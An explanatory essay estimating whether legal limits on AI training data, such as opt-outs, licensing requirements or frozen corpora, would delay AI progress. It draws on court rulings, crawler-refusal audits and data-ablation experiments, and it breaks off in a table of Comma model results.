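# Whether restricting training data would delay AI progress

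## The case for delay through data, and the substitution reply

Training data are the text, code, images and other material from which an AI model learns. A data restriction is any law, court order, contract or technical barrier that keeps some of that material out of training. Authors, publishers and privacy campaigners mostly want restrictions because they care about consent, payment or privacy. Some people who fear the dangers of advanced AI also hope that having less data will slow developers down and give safety research and governments time to catch up. Critics answer that developers will train on other material, or that other developers will carry on regardless.

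Calls for slower AI progress now come from inside the industry too. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the leading developer Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that the nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) found that Anthropic builds its systems about twice as quickly as it did a year earlier. Someone who wants a slowdown may still doubt that data law is the way to achieve it.

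### What data do in training

Developers train a large language model in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large corpus, and each wrong guess leads to a small adjustment of the model. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, attributes most of a model's knowledge and general language ability to this stage. The corpus for these models mixes web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and text in many languages, and about 10 trillion of its tokens are synthetic, meaning that a model wrote or rewrote them. The developers then continue the same training on about 1.9 trillion tokens, chosen more carefully and presented in increasingly long passages.

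Post-training, the last stage, teaches the pretrained model to follow instructions, reason and carry out tasks. Much of it is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a checker scores the attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to a good score.

Pretraining uses far more data than post-training. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives counts for two openly documented model families. The developers of Olmo 3 used 5.93 trillion tokens in the main stage of pretraining and 45 billion in post-training, a ratio of about 130 to 1. For the other family, the figures are 8 trillion and 37.5 billion, a ratio of more than 200 to 1. A rule against scraped web pages or unlicensed books would therefore mainly affect pretraining.

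Recent progress, however, owes much to post-training. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an account of an international scientific assessment, reports that developers are increasingly turning to post-training for improvements. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, from the research institute Epoch AI, reports that the best score on the institute's index of AI ability grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. The change roughly coincided with the spread of reasoning models and reinforcement learning. The pretraining corpus still matters because reinforcement learning needs a pretrained model to start from. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei argued that several companies could suddenly build good reasoning models if they started with a strong pretrained one.

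### Effective compute and the compute multiplier

A model's ability depends on data, algorithms, and compute (the number of calculations used in training). Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards* names all three as the drivers of recent progress. Researchers compare them by expressing each in terms of compute.

Effective compute is compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms and data. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) counts only the gains from algorithms. By its figures, OpenAI trained GPT-4 with roughly 10,000 times the compute of GPT-2, and algorithmic efficiency improved threefold a year for about four years, a gain of about 80-fold. Effective compute therefore grew some 800,000-fold between the two models.

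The compute multiplier serves the same purpose for a single change. Amodei illustrates it with a model that costs $10 million to train and solves 40% of a set of coding tasks. An improvement worth a "2x" multiplier lets a developer reach the same 40% for $5 million. Losing data has the opposite effect. If a developer loses part of its corpus and now has to spend $20 million to reach 40%, the compute multiplier of the loss, *m*, is 2, because the developer needs twice the compute for the same ability. If it has no more money or chips, its $10 million now buys only the ability that $5 million bought before. An *m* of 1 would mean that the loss did not change the compute needed.

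Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, supply an equation that makes this more exact. They fitted the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks to a single scale of ability, and then related ability *C* to training compute *F*:

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

Here *k* is the gain in ability from a given proportional increase in compute, and *b* is the quality of everything else in the training recipe, including data. If a restriction lowers *b* by Δ, the compute needed to reach the old level of ability rises by a factor of *m* = exp(Δ/*k*). With their average *k* of 0.168, a loss of 0.1 on the ability scale, a little under a fifth of what the best models gain in a year, gives an *m* of about 1.8. But *k* is hard to pin down, so *m* is only a rough estimate. Their estimates of *k* for three generations of Meta's Llama models run from 0.12 to 0.20, which puts *m* between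 1.65 and 2.3 for the same loss of ability.

Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given ability has fallen about sixfold a year, with a range from no improvement to fiftyfold, and they call this algorithmic progress. But *b* in the equation includes better data as well as better algorithms, so some of that progress may be data progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 came from two changes, the switch to the transformer design and a "rebalancing" known as Chinchilla scaling, which meant training a model of a given size on more data. It would be odd to count on an improvement that uses more data to make up for a shortage of data.

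### The argument and the two replies

The argument for delay through data has five premises.

1. Developers need large amounts of data to make more capable models.
2. Much of that data belongs to people who can refuse its use.
3. Courts, regulators or technical barriers can enforce the refusal.
4. Losing the data slows AI progress.
5. The time gained is useful.

If all five premises hold, restricting training data would usefully delay AI progress. The token counts above support the first, at least for pretraining. Evidence from images supports the second. Shcherbakov, Dalaud and Peukert (2025), in *AI needs better data than the law allows*, examined LAION-5B, one of the largest public image datasets, and found that fewer than 0.01% of its images carried a clear licence for unrestricted use. A rule requiring permission in advance could therefore remove nearly all of the dataset, but the figure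 does not show how many owners would refuse if a developer asked, let alone paid. The third premise depends on laws that courts are still interpreting.

Most of the dispute concerns the fourth premise, which claims both that a developer who loses data will reach a given ability later and that the world will reach it later.

Defenders of the substitution reply argue that the developer will not be late. They can grant that models need a great deal of data, since it does not follow that models need the restricted data. A developer who loses news sites and novels can train more than once on what remains, improve its algorithms, generate synthetic text, buy private records, do more reinforcement learning or spend more on chips. If these measures together bring *m* back to nearly 1, the restriction has cost the developer some money but has not delayed it.

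Defenders of the reply tend to overlook that developers already do all of these things. K2-Horizon's corpus included 10 trillion synthetic tokens without any ban, so those tokens cannot be counted as a response to one. Only the extra substitution that a restriction causes would offset the loss. How much extra is possible depends on whether developers have been holding back, perhaps because scraped data were cheaper, or were already substituting as fast as they knew how.

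The counterfactual reply is that even if a restricted developer falls behind, AI progress worldwide does not slow. On this view, developers in other countries, or developers who ignore the rule, reach the same ability at about the same time, or progress comes by a different route, such as systems that learn mainly by trial and error and need little human writing. The appeal to other developers also counts against the third premise, because it implies that enforcement stops at a border. The appeal to another route threatens the fifth premise as well, because delaying one kind of AI is worth less if the delay hastens a more dangerous kind.

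### Where the argument began

By 2022, people worried about AI risk were discussing restricting training data to slow AI progress, largely on the forum LessWrong. The clearest early statement is *Should we push for requiring AI training data to be licensed*, which argued that faster gains in ability leave less time for safety research, and that a duty to license training data would "severely reduce" the data available to language models. The post also suggested that wealthy backers could fund artists in a lawsuit against OpenAI over its image generator DALL·E 2, much as the investor Peter Thiel had funded the lawsuits against the news site Gawker.

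The replies raised most of the arguments found in the later debate. One commenter feared that scarce data would push developers away from text predictors, which seemed fairly benign to the commenter, towards reinforcement learning agents, which need much less copyrighted material. Another answered that the most likely danger was a large language model combined with a reinforcement learning system. If so, restricting text would still affect a necessary part. Others thought that the plan would give the lead to groups outside the United States, or that it came far too late. A commenter who doubted that American copyright law could stop training on public data added that a new rule would favour places with little respect for law and giant companies able to pay for licences.

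*How promising are legal avenues to restrict AI training data?* (December 2022) proposed a slightly different mechanism, a law requiring anyone who scrapes the web to exclude the data of people who have denied consent. Even if few people did so, keeping their data out or removing it later might be expensive, and "this could at least buy time". The delay would come from the cost of compliance, with hardly any data lost. Replies suggested copyright suits and deletion requests under European privacy law. Another commenter pointed out that websites could already turn crawlers away with a robots.txt file, which large companies presumably respected, so a law might change little.

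The bluntest version of the substitution reply came in answer to a separate forum question about whether copyright suits against language model makers were slowing the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work). The only person who answered thought the suits were speeding it up very slightly by making simulated data a higher priority. They argued that a somewhat smaller dataset would make a difference of "a few hours' training time", and that scale, algorithms and compute mattered instead. They cited the Go programs AlphaGo, which learned partly from human games, and AlphaZero, which learned without them and played better.

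Five extra hours on a three-month training run is an *m* of about 1.002. That might be right for a lawsuit that removes one collection of books, but the answer gives no reason to think it right for a rule that leaves developers with only public-domain and purchased material. The Go example also makes substitution look easier than it is in some other fields, because a program can use the rules of Go to determine exactly who won. Results in code and mathematics can be checked almost as exactly, but those in history, medicine and ordinary conversation cannot.

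By 2023 an organiser in touch with artists and journalists had drafted a plan for a funder to support creatives' lawsuits, arguing that existing laws could restrict developers sooner than new ones. Some readers disliked the alliance with creatives. One critic raised the stronger objection that even if the artists won, AI progress might not be delayed, because developers could pay royalties and then train as before. The critic also doubted that any case, including appeals, would finish in time to matter.

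### What campaign groups ask for

Several organisations that campaign on AI risk have taken up the idea, generally well down their lists of proposals. PauseAI (2024) wants a treaty to halt the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 until developers know how to build them safely. Among other measures to slow AI development, it calls for a ban on training on copyrighted material, which it says would help with copyright problems and slow both the growth of inequality and progress towards superintelligence. Existential Risk Observatory's *AI Policy Proposals* (2023) lists a similar ban last of its fifteen proposals. The ban is meant to protect authors and "increase safety by slowing down capability advancement".

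The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, makes a milder request in *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms*. It backs closer regulatory scrutiny of training data, arguing that this would reduce bias, stop companies profiting from unpaid work and, by ensuring responsible sourcing, slow capabilities research. A more recent petition to the European Union, WeMove Europe's *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026), calls for stronger data protection and a temporary pause on dangerous systems. However, none of its six specific demands limits training data, so any delay would come from the pause.

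None of these four groups says how long a data restriction would delay AI progress. PauseAI and Existential Risk Observatory treat the slowdown as obvious and focus on arguing for a pause.

The creators' own campaigns seek terms for the use of their work rather than a delay in AI progress. The News International's *Artists launch 'Stealing Isn't Innovation' campaign against AI use* describes a campaign with about 800 supporters, launched in January 2026, that seeks licensing agreements, stronger enforcement of copyright and a right to opt out. Its organisers present licensing as a way to support innovation. Safety campaigners and artists do march together. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* describes a London protest where PauseAI's chief executive listed art and labour among the marchers' concerns. But if artists license their work, as the campaign proposes, developers still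 get the data.

### From argument to estimate

Both replies depend on amounts, so settling them requires an estimate of the delay, which is how much later an ability arrives under the restriction than it would have without it. The estimate takes seven steps.

1. Define the rule: which data it removes, from whom and from what date. Then describe the baseline, which is what would have happened to data and to AI progress without it.
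2. Measure how much ability the lost data carried, and express the loss as a compute multiplier.
3. Subtract what developers can replace through reuse, better algorithms, synthetic data, reinforcement learning and private data, counting only what they would not have done anyway.
4. Convert the remaining multiplier into calendar time, using the rate at which effective compute grows.
5. Count the developers whom the rule does not bind, and ask how soon they would reach the same ability.
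6. Check the result against earlier forecasts that AI would run short of data.
7. Judge whether the time is worth having, given what people would do with it and what the restriction would cost.

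## Define the restriction and what would have happened without it

PauseAI and Existential Risk Observatory demand "a ban on training on copyrighted material", which could mean several rules with very different effects. A strict version would remove most of the web, because copyright covers almost everything people write from the moment they write it, while a loose version might remove only pirated books. Estimating the delay requires answering five questions.

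1. Which data does the rule cover?
2. Which developers must obey it?
3. From what date?
4. Does it reach copies that developers already hold, and models that they have already trained?
5. How would anyone find a breach?

The fourth question can matter as much as the first. *The first copyright ruling on generative AI training is a win* (Lee, 2025) quotes a judge's account of how Anthropic built its library. One of its founders downloaded at least five million books from the pirate site LibGen in June 2021, and the company took at least two million more from another pirate library in July 2022. Authors sued in 2024. A law passed that year against collecting new data would have left all of those files on Anthropic's servers. A ban on new crawling has the same weakness, because a company that has crawled the web for years loses only the newest pages, while a newcomer loses nearly all of the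 web.

A trained model keeps much of what it learned from a text after the developer deletes the file, and it can write synthetic data that pass some of this on to the next model. A rule that makes developers delete the files but lets them keep the model therefore removes less information than it seems to.

The fifth question has already come up in court. In *Like Company v Google*, a Hungarian publisher alleged that Google had trained its Gemini models on the publisher's articles, but there was no evidence that it had. In the European Publishers Council's *AI Cannot Build Its News Services at Journalism's Expense* (2026), the council's director, Angela Mills Wade, asked how publishers can enforce their rights when they cannot find out whether a developer used their work. A model's output occasionally shows what it was trained on, though few pages in a corpus of trillions of tokens will leave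 such clear evidence. A survey of European rulings on the legal news site Mondaq describes a Munich case from November 2025 in which simple prompts led ChatGPT to repeat large parts of German song lyrics almost word for word.

### Three example rules

Three hypothetical rules, from mild to severe, show how much the answers matter. Each would start on 1 January 2027 and apply to any company that trains or sells models in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom. Companies could keep selling models they had already trained.

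- The **opt-out rule** requires developers to drop pages from sites that refuse AI crawlers.
- The **permission-only rule** lets developers train only on public-domain, openly licensed or purchased material. "Purchased" means that the developer has paid for a licence to train. Buying one copy of a book is not enough.
- The **frozen-corpus rule** forbids the use of any data collected or improved after the starting date.

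| Rule | Copies already held | New synthetic text from existing models | How an auditor could find a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-out | Developers must remove pages from refusing sites before the next training run | Allowed | Compare the developer's list of sources with archived copies of each site's crawler settings |
| Permission-only | Developers must remove everything without a licence or public-domain status | Allowed | Ask for the licence or public-domain record behind each source |
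| Frozen-corpus | Developers may keep and use them | Forbidden | Compare the corpus with a sealed copy made on the starting date, and test whether the model knows of later events |

The rules reduce the available training data at different times. The permission-only rule removes a large part of the corpus on the first day, though developers can then recover some of it by buying licences. The opt-out rule also removes text immediately, and the loss grows if more sites refuse. Under the frozen-corpus rule, developers lose no text at first but fall further behind the baseline each year, because they can't add new material or filter and rewrite the old. They may still do reinforcement learning on tasks they already have, because a model's attempts at those tasks count as part of training rather than as collected data.

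The frozen-corpus rule is also the hardest to enforce. If a model can name the winner of a 2028 election, it must have had access to newer data, but training on a better-cleaned version of old text leaves no such obvious sign.

### How far real restrictions go

At the end of 2026 the European Union has something close to the opt-out rule. The United Kingdom has a permission rule for training done within its borders. The United States has neither, and its courts are still deciding how much unlicensed training existing law allows.

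The American doctrine of fair use permits some uses of protected work without permission. To decide whether a use is fair, a judge considers its purpose, the kind of work used, how much was copied and the effect on the work's market. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training a language model on lawfully acquired books was fair use. The National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026) explains that he also accepted Anthropic's scanning of printed books it had bought, but rejected its defence for pirated ones. On that reasoning a developer must buy a copy but does not need a licence, which is far looser than the permission-only rule. In the same month another California judge, Vince Chhabria, ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, but stressed that the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence and that training is not always fair. That case continues over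 Meta's alleged sharing of pirated books while it downloaded them.

On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit became the first federal appeals court to rule on fair use in AI training. It held that the legal research company ROSS Intelligence had no fair-use defence for training a search tool on Westlaw headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters' editors write. Mondaq's *Third Circuit Addresses Fair Use In AI Training* explains that the ruling has limited reach because the tool returned passages from existing judgments and competed directly with Westlaw, and the judges expressly distinguished it from AI that generates new text. *3rd Circ. Won't Rehear Ross' Westlaw AI Copyright Appeal* (Moreno, 2026) reports that the court refused to rehear the case on 2 December.

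The ruling could still matter for language models because the judges' view of harm included damage to a developing market for licensing headnotes as training data. Baker Botts' *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) points out that this is hard to reconcile with the two California decisions. Judge Chhabria thought the argument circular, since a copyright owner loses a licence fee only if the law entitled them to one. If other courts prefer the Third Circuit's view, every licensing deal that one developer signs will make it a little harder for the next to train without paying, but under Judge Chhabria's view the deals would not affect whether unlicensed training is legal.

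The case most likely to test this for chatbots combines a dozen or so suits against OpenAI and Microsoft. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that in September the parties asked Judge Sidney Stein to decide the fair-use question without a trial. On 6 November he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups, but he had not yet ruled. *2nd Circ. Reopens Publishers' Copyright Suit Against OpenAI* (Weld, 2026) reports that on 4 December, in a separate case, the Second Circuit revived two media companies' claims over articles that they say OpenAI took to train ChatGPT. The judges agreed that removing copyright information, such as an author's name, can be a form of infringement.

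So far, the requirement to destroy data has come from a settlement. On 20 July 2026 a federal judge approved Anthropic's agreement to pay $1.5 billion to the copyright owners of about 482,000 books, roughly $3,000 a book before fees. Anthropic must also destroy the files it took from the two pirate libraries and any copies made from them. It told the court that none of those datasets was in the training corpus of any language model it had released commercially. If so, the settlement removed data that no product depended on and probably caused almost no delay.

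None of these American cases has ended with an order to destroy a trained model. The closest ruling, described in Mondaq's *GEMA v. Suno*, came from Munich on 31 July 2026, when judges found that the music generator Suno's model retained copies of protected songs. They ordered Suno to stop using the works and to hand over records of how it had used them. Suno says it will appeal. If the order stands and Suno cannot remove the songs from its model, it may have to retrain the model or withdraw it in Germany, which would cost far more than deleting files.

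#### The European opt-out

The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, meaning automated analysis to find patterns, unless the rightholder has expressly reserved that use. Reservations for online material should be machine-readable. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to find and respect these reservations.

*Like Company v Google* is the first generative AI case to reach the EU's Court of Justice. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026. According to Hannes Snellman's *AI And Copyright* (2026), Szpunar said the court should not answer the questions about training, because there was no evidence that Google had trained on the publisher's articles. He added that the mining exception would in principle cover training language models if the developer had lawful access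 and the owner had not opted out. Most of the opinion concerns a chatbot fetching an article to answer a user's question, rather than training. The opinion does not bind the judges, but they usually follow their advisers and will rule in the coming months, according to Landauro and Foo's *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026).

The form of a valid opt-out is still in dispute. A Dutch court held in 2024 that a site that had opted out only for certain large AI crawlers had not done so for a smaller company's crawler. A Hamburg appeal court found that a photographer had not shown that his agency's written opt-out was machine-readable by the standards of 2021. The defendant was LAION, the nonprofit that built the image dataset in which Shcherbakov and colleagues found so few clear licences. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December as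 the date for the decision of Germany's highest civil court.

#### The United Kingdom and disclosure laws

In March 2026 the British government dropped its preference for a European-style opt-out and put off a decision. Its *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence* lists the four options it had consulted on: leaving the law alone, requiring licences in all cases, a broad exception for data mining, and an exception with an opt-out. A company that copies protected works in Britain for commercial training therefore still needs a licence, according to Simmons & Simmons' *A masterclass in can-kicking* (2026).

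As written, that resembles the permission-only rule, but it does not clearly apply to a model trained in another country. According to an article on Mondaq, ministers have no current plan to change the law for such models and have left the question to the courts. Getty Images lost its copyright claim against the image-model developer Stability AI in the High Court and has taken the case to the Court of Appeal. Artists and technology companies had both objected to the opt-out idea, artists because they feared losing bargaining power, and companies because they expected so many owners to refuse that the exception would be of little use.

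California's Training Data Transparency Act has been in force since 1 January 2026. According to PYMNTS's *Courts Split on Whether AI Training Is Fair Use*, it requires developers to disclose their sources, when they collected the data, and whether the data include copyrighted or personal material. The EU has a similar mandatory template. Neither law stops developers from training on the data they disclose, but the lists of sources could contribute to a delay by giving data owners and auditors a place to start.

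### How much of the web refuses

The effect of the opt-out rule depends on how many sites refuse and how much text they hold. In a 2024 audit cited by Lawenda (2026) in *Who sets the consent signal?*, Longpre and colleagues examined the websites behind three AI training corpora. They found restrictive crawler rules on 26.5% of the 2,000 sites that supplied the most tokens, but on 3.4% of a random sample.

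The share of data a developer would lose depends on both figures and on what fraction of the corpus comes from the top sites. If the top sites supply a fifth of the tokens, and the refusing sites in each group are of average size, the loss is 0.2 × 26.5% + 0.8 × 3.4%, or about 8%. If the top sites supply half, it is about 15%. The sites that refuse are also unlikely to be average in quality. Lawenda cites a survey in which 48% of the top news sites in ten countries blocked OpenAI's crawlers by the end of 2023, and a later comparison that found blocks on 60% of reputable news sites against 9% of misinformation sites. Losing reputable news pages may harm a model more than losing the same number of average tokens, but this would need to be measured.

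In his own study, Lawenda examined who decided to refuse AI training. In October 2026 he crawled every Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German site on lists drawn from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on. Of about 3.4 million sites that responded, 45,837 refused AI training. The rate ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. He then matched each site's settings against the templates of hosting companies and shop platforms, and found that their defaults accounted for 15% to 78% of the refusals. When a platform refuses by default, 60% to 95% of its sites refuse, compared with at most 2.1% when customers have to switch the refusal on.

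The law has not settled whether a platform's default counts as the owner's decision. The example opt-out rule counts every signal, whoever set it. A court that ignored defaults would discard more than three-quarters of the Czech refusals on Lawenda's list. But those refusals mostly come from small online shops, whose product pages are probably worth little to a developer.

His figures are also probably too low. Common Crawl obeys robots.txt files, so a site that blocks its crawler rarely appears in the archive. When Lawenda drew a random sample from the official register of Slovak domains, 4.30% of the working sites refused, compared with 2.94% on the Common Crawl list.

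Even without a new law, a site that starts to block Common Crawl disappears from later editions of the archive, but its old pages stay in the earlier ones. Many sites that refuse AI crawlers do not block Common Crawl at all. Among sites that name AI crawlers in their refusals, only 18% to 53%, depending on the country, name Common Crawl's, so a developer whose own crawler is blocked can often find the same pages in the archive. The opt-out rule would cover both the old pages and the pages of refusing sites that don't block Common Crawl.

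### The baseline

An estimate of delay is only as reliable as its forecast of what would have happened without the restriction. The UK government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence impact assessment* compares its options with doing nothing. In that baseline, officials expect the market for licensing works to AI developers to grow even without reform. An estimate of the permission-only rule's effect in Britain should therefore not attribute all future licences to the rule.

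#### Refusals that were happening anyway

Czech data show how a before-and-after comparison can overstate a law's effect. Archived copies of 25 shops on the platform Shoptet show that 23 gained a line refusing AI training between mid-August and mid-September 2026, apparently through one software update. Lawenda calculates that without Shoptet's template the Czech refusal rate would be 0.84% instead of 3.82%. If a new opt-out law had taken effect on 1 September, comparing the rates before and after would have credited the law with a more than fourfold rise caused by one company's default setting.

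Refusals can also have no effect, because some developers ignore them, or be redundant, because others obey them already. A simple formula takes care of both:

added loss = *r* − *h* × *r*₀

The rule removes an additional share of tokens equal to *r* − *hr*₀, where *r* is the share on refusing sites under the rule, *r*₀ is the share that would have been on refusing sites anyway, and *h* is the fraction of those refusals that developers would have honoured without the rule. This assumes that everyone complies with the rule. If *r* is 12% and *r*₀ is 10%, a naive estimate of the loss is 12%. But the rule adds only 7% if developers would have honoured half of the refusals, and 2% if they would have honoured all of them.

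So *h* matters a great deal, but it is hard to estimate. Common Crawl's compliance raises it. Old copies lower it, and so do crawlers that comply selectively, a behavior that a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues found among scrapers.

Shoptet may have chosen its default partly because European law gives such a signal legal force, and if so, the law caused some of the jump. But the law alone cannot explain the timing, because the Czech provision had been in force since January 2023, more than three years before the update.

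#### Losses that do not slow anyone down

The second error is to assume that losing data slows a developer's progress when something else was limiting that progress. A limit is binding if loosening it would speed up progress. If a developer has more good text than it has the compute to train on, compute is binding, and removing some of the text need not reduce the amount used in training.

A developer with enough compute to pretrain on 6 trillion tokens, about as many as Olmo 3's main pretraining stage used, might have 15 trillion usable tokens. The opt-out rule removes 7% of these and leaves about 14 trillion, so the developer still trains on 6 trillion. Its only loss is in quality, to the extent that the missing pages were better than the ones it uses instead. Entering "7% less data" into an equation relating data to ability would predict a weaker model and a delay by treating the smaller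 supply as a cut in the number of tokens used for training.

If the permission-only rule leaves the same developer with 2 trillion tokens, data immediately becomes the limit on training. The developer must then train on all of it three times, find other material or train a smaller model.

Under the frozen-corpus rule, the limit takes effect later. If the developer's compute lets it double the number of tokens it trains on each year, it will use up its 15 trillion tokens in about sixteen months. From then on, it lacks the text it would have added in the baseline. An estimate made on the first day would show no shortage of text, and one that assumed a shortage from the first day would overstate the delay by more than a year. Forecasts of when developers will run out of text estimate how near that point is for the industry as a whole.

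## Measure how much ability the lost data carried

To find out what a body of text contributes, researchers train one model on a corpus that includes it and another on a corpus with other text in its place. Both models have the same design and train on the same number of tokens. If the model trained with the text scores higher by more than chance would explain, the text contributed more than its replacement did.

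*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) defines the data compliance gap as the difference in scores when the missing text consists of pages whose owners refuse AI crawlers. Test points can't be converted directly into months of delay, so the gap first has to be expressed as a compute multiplier.

### From a score gap to a compute multiplier

The careful method is to train models of increasing size on each corpus and plot their scores against training compute. Researchers draw a curve through each series, choose a score, and read off the compute at which each curve reaches it. If models trained on the full corpus need 10²¹ calculations to score 60% and models trained on the restricted one need 2 × 10²¹, *m* is 2.

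*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a paper from a team at Apple, did this with more than 500 models, 53 for each dataset. It compared ways of choosing web pages, but the same arithmetic applies to a legal restriction. For each dataset, the team fitted one equation that predicts a model's error from its size and number of training tokens, and a second that converts the error into a percentage of correct answers. Models trained on unselected pages needed 4.7 times as much compute to match models trained on pages that resembled the benchmark questions. That figure is an average over ten benchmarks. The multiple was 1.8 on WinoGrande, which consists of pronoun puzzles, and 10.4 on ARC-Easy, which consists of school science questions, so a single *m* for "ability" depends on which abilities go into the average.

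Most tests of restricted data give two scores and no curves, so converting the gap between them into compute requires an estimate of how many points each doubling of compute adds. The Apple results allow a rough estimate. With 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model learns) and 140 billion training tokens, the model with selected pages scored 62.3 and the model with unselected pages 56.0. A multiplier of 4.7 is about 2.2 doublings of compute, so each doubling added about 2.8 points. With ten times as many tokens, the scores were 66.5 and 63.3. If the multiplier was still 4.7, each doubling added only 1.4 points, though this applies the multiplier beyond the range of compute for which the team fitted it. Scores flatten as models improve, so a small gap between strong models can represent as much compute as a large gap between weak ones.

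For a gap of *g* points, and *s* points per doubling of compute,

*m* = 2^(*g*/*s*)

with *s* somewhere between 1.4 and 2.8. This is the earlier equation *m* = exp(Δ/*k*) with benchmark points in place of the ability scale. A three-point gap gives an *m* between about 2 and 4.

### Dropping the sites that refuse

Fan and colleagues started from FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages from Common Crawl. They removed every document from sites that, in January 2025, blocked either all crawlers or those of any of eleven organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Common Crawl. This removed 8% of the tokens, roughly the share expected from the crawler audits. They then trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, one from the full corpus and one from the reduced corpus.

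On ten benchmarks of general knowledge and common sense, the model trained with the refused pages averaged 42.5 and the model trained without them averaged 42.8. The second model's higher average comes from WinoGrande, where it scored 57.5 against the first model's 52.2. Excluding WinoGrande, the first model averaged 41.4 and the second 41.1. Each corpus had only one training run, so either 0.3-point difference could be chance. At the exchange rate, these differences put *m* between about 0.86 and 1.16.

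The team also tried a harsher case, in which every news publisher opts out. They removed the articles of 1,158 listed publishers as well, which cut another 4% of the tokens. The average was 42.6. They saw no drop even on questions about recent changes and political claims, where news ought to help most.

They attribute this to other sites republishing the same facts. Before filtering, 0.354% of documents shared a run of 50 tokens with a *New York Times* article, and after filtering 0.267% still did. Blogs had copied whole articles, and several health sites had carried the same university press release. The example opt-out rule would leave these copies in place because it removes pages by host site rather than by author.

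The model without the refused pages did do worse on facts stored in tables, lists and databases, and on claims that someone had altered to deceive. To test medical data with less computation, Fan and colleagues took a model already trained on 1.6 trillion permitted tokens and trained it on 100 billion more, with or without the refused medical sites. Including those sites raised the score on questions about biomedical research from 61.4 to 63.0, and on claims about public health and science from 44.5 to 46.9. Adding back refused news or science sites moved the same scores by about a point at most. But the medical sites held about 10 billion tokens, compared with 1 billion for news and 1.4 billion for mathematics and science, so part of their effect may come from volume.

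Removing data on one subject can reduce ability in that subject far more than a general average shows. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from training data as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They used models trained on unfiltered text to estimate what cut in compute would have had the same effect. In their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, removing medical documents worsened performance on medical text as much as cutting compute about 30-fold. Removing individual medical tokens, including those in documents about other subjects, was equivalent to a cut of more than 7,000-fold. Scores on subjects outside medicine barely changed.

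The gap between 30 and 7,000 shows how much medicine a model can learn from bits of medical text in other documents, which fits Fan and colleagues' explanation. Neither figure applies to the opt-out rule, because Rathi and Radford removed a whole subject, whereas the rule removes certain owners' pages and leaves everyone else's medical pages in the corpus.

Apertus, a family of open models from a Swiss public research project, is the closest example of training under the opt-out rule at a realistic size. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, checked the crawler settings of up to two million of the largest web domains in January 2025. For sites that refused crawling, they removed all archived data back to 2013, which was about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the rest. They still trained models of 8 and 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. They report that the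 models approach the best fully open models on multilingual benchmarks and match or beat some models whose makers publish the weights but not the data.

Apertus shows that a developer can honour refusals and still train a competent large model. It doesn't show how much ability was lost by leaving out the refused pages, because the project didn't train a matching 70-billion-parameter model with them included. Its models also differ from their rivals in many other ways, including their 1,811 languages and a training method that discourages verbatim recall. In one of the project's small experiments, mixing a better selection of educational web pages into the last 100 billion tokens raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score from 44.7 to 45.4, a gain about twice the size of the gap that Fan and colleagues found in either direction.

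### Training only with permission

The best test of the permission-only rule is Comma, a pair of models that Kandpal, Lester and colleagues present in *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025). They gathered eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources, including research papers, patents, court decisions, old books, open-source code and Wikipedia. They excluded text written by models and sources where someone other than the owner might have attached the licence. Their criteria were stricter than the example rule, which also allows purchased and new synthetic text.

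A matched test compared 1.7-billion-parameter models, each trained on 28 billion tokens from a different corpus. The model trained on the Comma corpus averaged 40.8 on seven benchmarks. The model trained on the Pile, an older mixture that includes unlicensed text, averaged 39.6, and the one trained on OSCAR, a lightly filtered web corpus, averaged 40.9. The model trained on FineWeb, a modern, carefully filtered web corpus, averaged 43.7. At the exchange rate, the 2.9-point gap between Comma and FineWeb implies that *m* is about 2 to 4.

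The difference is mostly in everyday knowledge. Comma matched FineWeb on school science and academic subjects, but trailed by eight points on both HellaSwag, which tests the ability to predict how an ordinary situation continues, and PIQA, which tests physical common sense. Kandpal and colleagues suggest that their corpus has too few personal blogs, tutorials and pages about hobbies and sports. People rarely attach an open licence to such pages, and a developer would have to find and pay millions of small owners to get them under the permission-only rule.

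Kandpal and colleagues also trained two larger models with 7 billion parameters each and compared them with models of the same size and similar training budgets. The right-hand column leaves out the two programming tests.

| Model | Training tokens | Average of 11 tests | Average of 9 tests without code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comma v0.1-1T | 1 trillion | 54.7 | 58.9 |
| OpenLLaMA | 1 trillion | 54.5 | 59.8 |
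| MPT | 1 trillion | 54.3 | 59.7 |
| StableLM | 1 trillion | 54.0 | 59.9 |
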